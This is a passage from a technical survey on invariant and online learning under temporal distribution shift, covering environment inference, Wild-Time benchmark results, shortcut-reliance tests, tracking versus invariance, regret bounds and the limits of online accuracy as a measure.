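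| FOIL | Yes | Yes | No | Neighbouring moments share an environment |

EIIL looks the easiest to adapt. It tunes a separate probability for every example, which an online learner cannot do, but a quicker rule may be enough. Creager and colleagues used one on a large set of online comments, and it ended up separating the examples the reference model got right from those it got wrong. A learner with a frozen reference model could sort each new example this way as soon as its label arrived. If the reference model used colour, then throughout the stream about 15% of examples would go to the group it got wrong, so neither environment would disappear for months. The learner would still need many examples from both groups to estimate the penalty, and someone would have to decide when to freeze the reference model and whether its main feature was spurious.

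An online ZIN would have to store old examples with their side information. If $z$ is the date, every new example also lies outside the range on which $\rho$ was trained. A variable whose values recur, such as the month or the temperature, would avoid this problem, but it would still have to meet both conditions.

FOIL's vote includes examples up to $r$ steps ahead, so an online version would have to delay each environment label or use only past neighbours. It could keep one final layer per environment and assign new examples by the layers' recent losses. But FOIL also relabels old examples whenever the representation changes, which requires storing them. The final layers for absent environments would also go out of date as the network learned.

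Recent work has relaxed some of these requirements, but as of December 2026 no published method appears to infer environments from a plain stream and train an invariant predictor on them. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) does not require the number of environments in advance, but it assigns environments to a fixed collection of trajectories rather than a stream. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) alternate between updating the model and the environments on small batches. Their environments are transformations of the data, such as rotations, so someone has to choose a family of transformations that changes the spurious feature.

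Two other methods are closer to working on a stream. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) infers how environments evolve over a series of snapshots of a network and predicts the next one, which a learner could use to prepare for a change. *Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a changing system using a few examples from the current environment instead of environment labels. A stream's latest examples could be used this way, as long as no change point fell among them. However, the model first has to learn from a range of environments how to use such examples, and it is designed to adapt to each environment rather than to find one predictor that works in all of them.

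## Do invariance methods help on real data ordered in time?

Invariance methods have not reliably beaten ordinary training on real data ordered in time. The largest test dates from 2022, and smaller ones from 2025 and 2026 had similar results. However, these tests measure accuracy on later data, which can fall for several reasons, so they don't show whether a model stopped using a spurious feature.

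### The Wild-Time benchmark

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, collected five datasets with dated examples and defined six prediction tasks:

- **Yearbook:** predict a student's recorded gender from a portrait in an American school yearbook (1930 to 2013).
- **Satellite images:** assign an image to one of 62 types of land use (2002 to 2017).
- **Readmission and mortality:** predict from diagnosis and treatment codes whether a patient will return to hospital within 15 days, or die during the stay (2008 to 2019).
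- **Headlines:** assign a HuffPost headline to one of 11 topics (2012 to 2018).
- **Preprints:** assign the title of a research paper to one of 172 subject categories (2007 to 2022).

The benchmark evaluates models in two ways. With a fixed split, models train on all data up to a cut-off date and are tested on all data after it. Yearbook models, for example, train on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and are tested on portraits from 1971 to 2013. In the streaming scheme, models train on one time step after another, and each version is tested on the next few steps, such as the next ten years of portraits.

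Yao and colleagues chose each cut-off by trying several and keeping the one where ERM lost the most accuracy. This makes the fixed split especially hard on ERM, which should favour the alternatives.

### Time windows as environments

The examples have dates but no environment labels, so Yao and colleagues slid a window of $L$ time steps over the training period and treated each position as an environment. A period of $T$ steps gives $T-L+1$ environments. For example, seven years and a three-year window give five environments: the first covers years 1 to 3, the second covers years 2 to 4, and the fifth covers years 5 to 7. The windows were five years long for Yearbook, four for preprints, three for satellite images and two for headlines.

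Three methods used these environments: IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO. CORAL penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the model's features, while GroupDRO minimises the loss in the environment where the model does worst. A fourth method, LISA, blends pairs of examples that share a label, so that other differences between them matter less. It ran without windows because it does not need environment labels.

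A sliding window requires no known change points, but it assumes that conditions are fairly steady within a window and differ between windows. With $L$-year windows, an abrupt change between two years leaves $L-1$ windows with data from both before and after it. This affects only 4 of the 37 five-year windows over Yearbook's 41 training years, but 3 of the 7 four-year windows over ten years of preprints.

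The choice of windows can also change the outcome of a test. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, divided 40 weeks of network traffic into blocks of 9, 30 or 44 days and trained the same forecasting model on each version. Forecasting error and forgetting changed substantially with block length. The shortest blocks were also the most sensitive to small shifts in their boundaries. The study compared continual-learning methods and included no invariance method, but using windows as environments involves the same arbitrary choice.

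### Accuracy after the cut-off

The table shows average scores on the fixed split. The first row covers held-out examples from the training years, and the other rows cover later years. The mortality scores are areas under the ROC curve (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), not accuracies. Fine-tuning continues training on each new time step, and A-GEM is a version of GEM that needs less computation and stores 1,000 old examples.

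| Method | Yearbook | Satellite | Readmission | Mortality | Headlines | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training years | 98.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 | 90.9 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| ERM | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| IRM | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| CORAL | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| GroupDRO | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
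| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| A-GEM | 81.0 | 44.1 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 50.3 |

IRM beat ERM on two of the six tasks, by 1.0 point on Yearbook and 3.3 on mortality. Both leads were smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's score over three runs, which was 6.2 points on Yearbook and 9.0 on mortality. IRM trailed by about 5 points on readmission, 9 on satellite images and 10 on preprints.

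Mortality was the best task for invariance methods. All four beat ERM and beat the continual-learning methods by more than 12 points. But on readmission, which uses the same hospital records as inputs, all four did worse than ERM and the continual-learning methods. Yao and colleagues' figures also show continual learning doing better than invariant learning on preprints, although they write that it did worse on every task except Yearbook.

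### Window length and overlap

Yao and colleagues also ran IRM with non-overlapping windows and without sliding windows, presumably treating each time step as its own environment in the latter case.

| Version of IRM | Yearbook | Satellite | Readmission | Mortality | Headlines | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sliding windows | 77.1 | 45.3 | 57.9 | 76.3 | 71.7 | 35.1 |
| Overlapping windows | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
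| Separate windows | 77.2 | 49.7 | 54.3 | 73.1 | 69.6 | 38.9 |

They conclude that sliding windows improve invariance methods. This held for GroupDRO on all six tasks and for CORAL on five, but IRM's average score fell on four. Overlapping windows did better than separate ones in 14 of the 18 combinations of method and task, with the exceptions being satellite images for all three methods and preprints for IRM.

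Window length also had an inconsistent effect. Shortening the Yearbook windows from five years to two lowered IRM's accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% and GroupDRO's from 77.1% to 73.4%, but shortening the satellite windows from three years to two raised IRM's accuracy from 45.0% to 48.5%.

Overlapping windows give little weight to the newest data, because training draws equally from every window and the last year appears in only one. If training uses all seven preprint windows, the final year's share of examples falls from 12% under ERM to less than 4%. This could explain why IRM did better on preprints with separate windows. It cannot explain most of IRM's deficit there, since the version without sliding windows did no better.

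### Results along the stream

None of this training was online. For the fixed split, the methods drew random batches of 32 to 128 examples from the whole training period. In the streaming scheme, training on Yearbook used 100 updates for each year of data, with batches of 32 portraits. That is about eight times as many portraits as an average year supplies. The invariance methods could also use all past data, with no storage limit. Yao and colleagues report that, under these conditions, invariance methods did slightly better than continual learning on most tasks, but not on satellite images, headlines or preprints.

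*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) reports results for the streaming scheme on four of the tasks. Its version of ERM trains on all the data so far. The "latest model" starts each year from the previous year's weights and trains only on the new year's data. The table shows average accuracy over the following three to ten years, depending on the task.

| Method | Yearbook | Satellite | Headlines | Preprints |
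|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.1% | 32.8% | 69.4% | 42.8% |
| IRM | 90.2% | 30.5% | 68.3% | 39.4% |
| CORAL | 88.6% | 31.8% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| GroupDRO | 86.4% | 30.8% | 67.6% | 40.6% |
| EWC | 92.8% | 18.0% | 70.1% | 43.2% |
| Latest model | 92.6% | 32.3% | 70.6% | 47.3% |

All three invariance methods did worse than both ERM and the latest model on every task. Of these, the latest model is closest to an online learner because it stores no old data, although it still makes repeated passes over the current year's data. Madaan and colleagues conclude that progress depends less on new algorithms than on finding reasonable assumptions about how the data will change.

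### Why the results differ from Coloured MNIST

The relation that IRM is supposed to keep may itself change. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, from concept shift, where $P(Y \mid X)$ changes too. Ahuja and colleagues found no advantage for IRM under covariate shift. Under concept shift, IRM can help only if some useful relation stays stable, as the relation between digit and label does in Coloured MNIST. If every useful relation drifts, the penalty pushes the model away from features that still help.

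The preprint task probably contains drift of this kind. Yao and colleagues cite the phrase "neural network attack", which once pointed mainly to computer security and later became more common in machine learning. A model should update its use of that phrase rather than ignore it. This fits the preprint results, where fine-tuning beat ERM by more than 4 points and IRM did worst. Class frequencies also changed over time in every Wild-Time task, and such changes can alter the best predictor, as in the earlier disease example.

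Yao and colleagues did not separate covariate shift from concept shift, which they name as a limitation. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites evidence that assuming only covariate shift is often unrealistic for real datasets. Wu and colleagues list seven time-series methods based on IRM, including FOIL, but say that research on concept shift in time series remains limited. They also describe error bounds for forecasts that get looser as the future distribution moves away from the training distribution, so an abrupt change can leave a forecaster with almost no guarantee.

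Neighbouring windows may also be too similar. Suppose colour's agreement with the label rises steadily from 80% to 90% over ten years. If each year is an environment, the digit-only predictor beats every colour-only predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds about 46. Four-year windows average out part of the change, so their agreement rates range only from 81.7% to 88.3%, and the threshold rises to about 95.

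Wild-Time and the study by Madaan and colleagues both set $\lambda$ to 1 on every task. In the colour example, this penalty would be far too weak to stop the model from using colour. The results therefore provide little evidence about how IRM would perform with a stronger penalty. One difficulty is choosing $\lambda$ without seeing future data. Yao and colleagues tuned their methods on held-out data from the training years, where a model that uses spurious features usually scores better than one that ignores them. A learner on a real stream would face the same problem.

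Finally, nobody knows which features in these datasets are spurious. In Yearbook, hairstyle and clothing are plausible candidates because fashions change, but the portraits have no labels for either. The test period also wasn't designed to reverse a correlation, as the test set in Coloured MNIST was. If hairstyle still helps to predict gender after 1970, a model that ignores it will score lower. A low score for IRM could therefore mean that it failed to ignore a spurious feature, or that it ignored one that was still useful. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) notes that IRM's performance depends on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is, and neither is known for Wild-Time.

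### Is later data simply harder?

Accuracy could drop on later examples because they are harder for any model, even if the relations have not changed. To check this, Yao and colleagues trained ERM on data from all years and scored it on the same later examples. Performance rose on five of the six tasks, including from 70.4% to 78.1% on headlines, but accuracy on readmission fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. The gains suggest that difficulty was not the main cause of the drop. However, the paper's description implies that the merged training data included many of the test examples, which would exaggerate the gains.

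Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, adjust for difficulty with a ratio. If $A(t, \tau)$ is the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained on data from time $t$, they compute

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

and cap the result at 1. The denominator is the accuracy of a model trained on the target period itself. Around 1970, one method's accuracy on Yearbook dropped from about 99% on current portraits to 77% on later ones, but its average ratio was still about 90%. Models trained on those later years also found them harder, so part of the drop came from the data.

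CORAL was the only environment-based invariance method in this study. On Yearbook, its accuracy on future years was 87.5%, against 91.8% for ERM, but the average ratios were much closer, at 96.3% and 96.8%. On satellite images, the ratios were 74.2% and 74.6%. CORAL therefore kept up with change about as well as ERM, but no better. However, the ratio compares each method with its own accuracy on the target period, so a method that learns little in any year can still score close to 100%.

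### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, measure reliance directly, though on artificial data. They trained an image network on eight broad categories from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, and then on four new categories. In two of the new categories, every training image had a small magenta patch in its top-left corner. They tested the network on images from those two categories, once with the patch visible and once with a black square over it.

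Their Einstellung Rigidity Index compares each continual learner with a network trained from scratch on the second phase only. (The Einstellung effect is the tendency of people to stick with a familiar solution when a better one exists.) The index has three parts:

- **Adaptation delay:** how many more passes over the data the continual learner needs to reach 60% accuracy.
- **Performance deficit:** how far its final accuracy falls below that of the network trained from scratch, with the patch visible.
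- **Relative reliance:** how much more accuracy it loses than that network when the black square covers the patch.

A learner that adapts quickly, has no deficit and relies more on the patch is probably using the shortcut. The table shows average accuracy over four runs. DER++ replays stored examples, GPM avoids updates that would disturb earlier tasks, and DGR replays examples from a generative model.

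| Method | Patch visible | Patch covered | Loss when covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 62.8% | 60.8% | 2.0 points |
| Fine-tuning | 60.0% | 69.5% | −9.5 points |
| EWC | 60.6% | 69.1% | −8.5 points |
| DER++ | 60.1% | 67.6% | −7.5 points |
| GPM | 60.2% | 69.4% | −9.2 points |
| DGR | 38.1% | 50.2% | −12.1 points |

The network trained from scratch relied slightly on the patch, although the 2-point difference is within the variation between runs. All five continual learners did better with the patch covered, so the patch distracted them instead of serving as a shortcut. All except DGR tended to reach moderate accuracy sooner than the network trained from scratch, but their final accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower. Some passages in the paper give the opposite signs for these results, but its table and discussion agree with the figures here.

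The experiment does not show that continual learning protects against shortcuts in general, because the first phase contained no patch and the network therefore had no old shortcut to carry over. In the tests by Lee and colleagues and by Busch and colleagues, the first task did contain a shortcut, and it affected later learning. Gu and Shi also did not test an invariance method, and the patch always appeared with the same two categories, so its relation to the label never varied during the second phase.

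Their approach could still fill a gap in Wild-Time. When the shortcut is unknown, they suggest covering the 2% to 5% of pixels that most influence a prediction, or replacing the background, and comparing the effect with that of random masks of the same size. On Yearbook, this test could show whether IRM relies less than ERM on hair or clothing, even if IRM is no more accurate. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured this for invariance methods on a natural stream.

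## Should an online learner ignore spurious features at all?

An online learner should ignore a spurious feature only if the feature is likely to fail later and the learner could not correct itself quickly when it does. Until the feature fails, using it lowers the learner's error on the stream, and researchers usually judge online learners by that error.

### The break-even point

On the seen part of Online Coloured MNIST, Javed and colleagues' plain online learner, which used colour, was 10.03 percentage points more accurate than their weight-variance method, which ignored it. Over a million steps, that is about 100,000 fewer errors. On the unseen part, where the relation between colour and label is reversed, using colour causes 65 more errors per hundred examples.

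Suppose that both models stop learning and that a share $q$ of all future examples comes from the reversed part. They make equally many errors when

$$10.03\,(1-q) = 65.00\,q, \qquad q = \frac{10.03}{75.03} \approx 13\%$$

About 154,000 reversed examples would cancel the gain from a million ordinary ones, because colour's agreement with the target across all the examples would then have fallen to 75%, the same as the digit's.

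The break-even share depends on how badly the feature fails and how much harm the errors do. It would be 29% if colour became uninformative, agreeing with the label half the time, and 67% if agreement fell only to 70%. If each error in the reversed part did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, ignoring colour would reduce total harm once more than 1.5% of future examples came from that part.

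### The case for tracking

A learner that keeps learning after the reversal loses much less. Suppose it tracks colour's agreement rate with the update rule from Section 3 and a step size of 0.001, and uses that rate to weigh colour against the digit. Ignoring random fluctuations, it follows colour for about 140 examples after the reversal, making about 90 extra errors, and then follows the digit. After about 1,600 examples, it has learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggests, which is right 90% of the time, 15 points more than the digit.

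*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed, with a small prediction problem and the board game Go, that tracking can help even in an environment that never changes. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes both experiments in detail. In the first, an agent moves at random among twenty positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. At each step it either moves or looks at the colour, and it has to predict the probability of seeing black. It cannot tell which position it occupies, and its memory holds a single number.

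The best fixed prediction is 50%, with an average cross-entropy of 0.69. A tracker that moved its prediction sharply towards each new observation had a cross-entropy of 0.10 when it looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 at 50% and 0.45 at 20%. The colours never change, but the agent tends to stay in one region for a while, so its last observation is informative. When the tracker looked rarely, letting its prediction move back towards 50% between looks reduced the cross-entropy further.

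In the Go experiment, one program learned a fixed evaluation of board patterns from 250,000 games against itself. The other, the tracking program, started each game with no knowledge and played 10,000 simulated games from the current position before every move. On a five-by-five board, the tracking program won 62.5% of games when both programs used only single-point patterns, and 86.5% when they used patterns of up to three by three points. It also needed less than half the computing time. Koop gives the example of a centre move that is usually good but loses in one particular position, where a corner move wins.

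In both experiments the learner's memory is too small to represent the whole world, so it does better when it uses that memory for its present surroundings. Javed and colleagues make the same point in favour of online learning, although they designed their own method to find relations that hold everywhere. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) proposes agents that never stop learning and learn faster about parts of the world that start to change.

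The seen part of Online Coloured MNIST offers little of this benefit. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both environments, so tracking doesn't change the yes-or-no predictions.

### When the first prediction has to be right

Tracking does not help a learner whose first mistakes could be disastrous. Javed and colleagues describe an agent that must decide not to jump off a cliff without ever having tried it. They also give the example of a parachute for landing a rover on Mars, where engineers cannot collect test data. In such cases the break-even share is close to zero, because one error can outweigh any number of small gains.

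Late labels also weaken the case for tracking. A lender may not find out for months whether a borrower defaults. Until the labels arrive, a tracker behaves like a frozen model and makes 0.65 extra errors per reversed example. At one example a minute, a delay of about 107 days would cancel the gain from a million earlier steps.

Continued training with ordinary ERM may only replace old spurious correlations with new ones, even though it keeps the model up to date with new data. The tracker described above, for example, scores 90% once it has learned the reversed colour correlation, but it is as vulnerable to the next reversal as it was to the first.

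One reply is that the model could learn from its errors after a change to stop relying on the misleading feature. Nobody has settled whether it would, or whether it would still rely on the feature enough to cause trouble at the next change. A second reply is that a network may already contain reliable features as well as spurious ones, so that retraining its last layer is enough. This is true of the linear learner on Online Coloured MNIST, whose ideal digit weight stays at 1.10 however the colour feature changes. The tests by Busch and colleagues in Section 6 suggest that it is less certain for a network that has to learn its own features.

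Continued training is also more promising when the model learns from the results of its own actions, because those actions are interventions and can separate causes from mere correlates. It is least promising when the change is sudden, such as when a model that has only made predictions begins to act on them.

A learner can use different approaches for different parts of what it knows. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) splits a linear relation into fixed and changing parts, much as the bandit method in Section 5 does. With no data from the new period, the method predicts from the fixed part alone. It then estimates the changing part once a few recent examples arrive. A later Go program by Silver similarly combined long-term and short-term memory. Against the weakest level of an established program, it won 5% of games with long-term memory alone, 18% with short-term memory alone and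 32% with both.

### A game against new environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, ask how well any learner can do as new environments keep arriving. They describe the problem as a game between a player and an adversary, with a fixed set of basic environments. Each round has three steps:

1. The player chooses a predictor, with parameters $\beta_t$.
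2. The adversary chooses a weight $\lambda_{t,e}$ for each basic environment $e$. The weights add up to 1 and define the environment for this round.
3. The player suffers the weighted average of the predictor's risks, $f_t(\beta_t) = \sum_e \lambda_{t,e} R^e(\beta_t)$.

The player's regret after $T$ rounds is defined as in Section 1, except that each round is a whole environment instead of a single example, so the player faces no sampling noise. The analysis also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption.

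IRM aims at low risk in the worst environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this is too cautious when environments are not chosen to cause harm. A player who guards against the worst case in every round would never change its predictor, even if the same mild environment appeared a thousand times. A player who minimises regret can accept some avoidable losses as long as the average regret per round shrinks. Rosenfeld and colleagues present the online game as a supplement to worst-case analysis, which they still consider appropriate where a tiny mistake is fatal.

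The first version of the game allows only non-negative weights, so every new environment is a mixture of the basic ones. In the colour example, colour's agreement rate then always lies between 80% and 90%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that an adversary can force regret to grow in proportion to $\log T$, unless one predictor is optimal in every basic environment. This holds even if the player knows all the basic environments in advance. ERM, which always chooses the predictor with the lowest total risk so far, achieves this rate.

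The regret can be tiny in practice. For a colour-only predictor whose confidence stays between 80% and 90%, the upper bound on total regret after a million rounds is about 0.8, compared with a total loss of about 420,000. ERM can therefore be almost perfect by this measure while relying entirely on colour. A digit-only predictor has a regret of about 0.21 per round against the best predictor that uses both features, and this does not shrink with more rounds.

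The second version allows some negative weights, so that new environments can lie beyond the old ones. The Coloured MNIST test environment is an example. It corresponds to a weight of 8 on the first training environment and −7 on the second, since $8 \times 0.80 - 7 \times 0.90 = 0.10$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove three results for this version:

- If the adversary can respond to the player's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks to zero.
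- If the adversary has to fix the whole sequence in advance, achieving this is possible but NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP.
- Even then, an adversary can force regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. A version of ERM with added random noise achieves this rate if it has a solver for the hard optimisation problem.

These results are less discouraging for real streams than they appear. The average of a strongly convex loss over any real dataset is also strongly convex. In all three proofs, the adversary's weighted loss is not strongly convex, so the "environment" would have to give some examples negative probability. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights may not produce a genuine distribution, and treat them as weights on the risks instead. The reversed colour environment is a genuine distribution, so ERM's logarithmic bound still applies there,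 with a larger constant.

In both versions, no method can improve on ERM's rate, or that of its noisy variant, without further assumptions. ERM may still rely on spurious features, however. If the stream is so unfavourable that the best fixed predictor is an invariant one, low regret guarantees that the learner's average loss approaches that predictor's loss, but only after the unfavourable environments have arrived.

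In the colour example, after a million ordinary examples, ERM on the whole history keeps following colour until about 154,000 reversed examples have arrived. That is the break-even point, where its extra errors have cancelled everything it gained from colour. ERM then follows the digit until reversed examples make up 80% of the history, after which it uses the reversed colour association. A tracker makes the first switch after about 140 reversed examples because it gives old data little weight. An invariant predictor needs no switch, but it is 10 points less accurate than a predictor that follows colour for as long as colour has not reversed.

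### What online accuracy rewards

For neural networks, the usual counterpart of regret is online accuracy, the share of labels the learner predicts correctly in each incoming batch before training on it. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) describes this score as what "an agent acting on the stream would have got right". Researchers also use online accuracy to choose a learner's settings. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), for example, uses the average over all the batches so far. On Online Coloured MNIST, this rule would choose settings that make the learner rely on colour.

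The score can also be high for a reason unrelated to the inputs. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) studied two streams of photographs in timestamp order. One contains 460,000 pictures of 10,788 landmarks, and the other 39 million pictures from about 700 locations. Successive photographs often share a label, presumably because people upload several pictures of one place together. A "blind" classifier can exploit this without using the images, by repeating the last label on the landmark stream and predicting the most common of the last ten labels on the location stream.

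Hammoud and colleagues also built a learner called OverAdapt to exploit the same pattern. It keeps a pretrained image network fixed and trains only the final layer on the most recent examples. The table compares it with a learner that trains every layer on random samples from the past. "Retained" is accuracy at the end of the stream on test images from the whole period.

| Method | Landmarks: online | Landmarks: retained | Locations: online | Locations: retained |
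|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind classifier | 50% | n/a | 17% | n/a |
| OverAdapt | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Random past samples | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

OverAdapt had the best online accuracy by far but had kept almost nothing of what it learned.

They propose using near-future accuracy instead, which tests the learner on examples that arrive a fixed number of steps later. They choose the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, so that conditions change as little as possible. The gap was 256 examples on the landmark stream and 16,384 on the location stream. With the gap, learners that trained only on recent landmark photographs lost about 70 points, while those that trained on random past samples scored about the same as before and overtook them. In a further comparison with a larger computing budget, CosineFC did best, with 38% on landmarks and 16% on locations,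 although its designers had not built it for fast adaptation.

Whether the original score is flawed depends on the learner's purpose. The tracker also succeeded in the black-and-white world by repeating the last label, and Koop calls the pattern there "temporal coherence" and treats it as useful information. Online accuracy is the right measure if the task is to label the next photograph on that server, but not if it is to recognise landmarks anywhere.

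Near-future accuracy would not reveal whether a learner relies on colour. In Online Coloured MNIST, a gap of 256 steps would usually fall within a single environment. Even after a switch, colour would agree with the target at least 80% of the time, so a learner that relies on it would still score about 85%. Retained accuracy has the same weakness if the test images come from the period the stream covers.

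To detect a learner that relies on a spurious feature, we have to test it directly with and without the suspected feature, as Gu and Shi did. When Lesort ran such a test with the coloured squares from Section 5, a network classified first-task images almost perfectly with the square and close to chance without it. The learner's score on the stream does not show which feature to remove.
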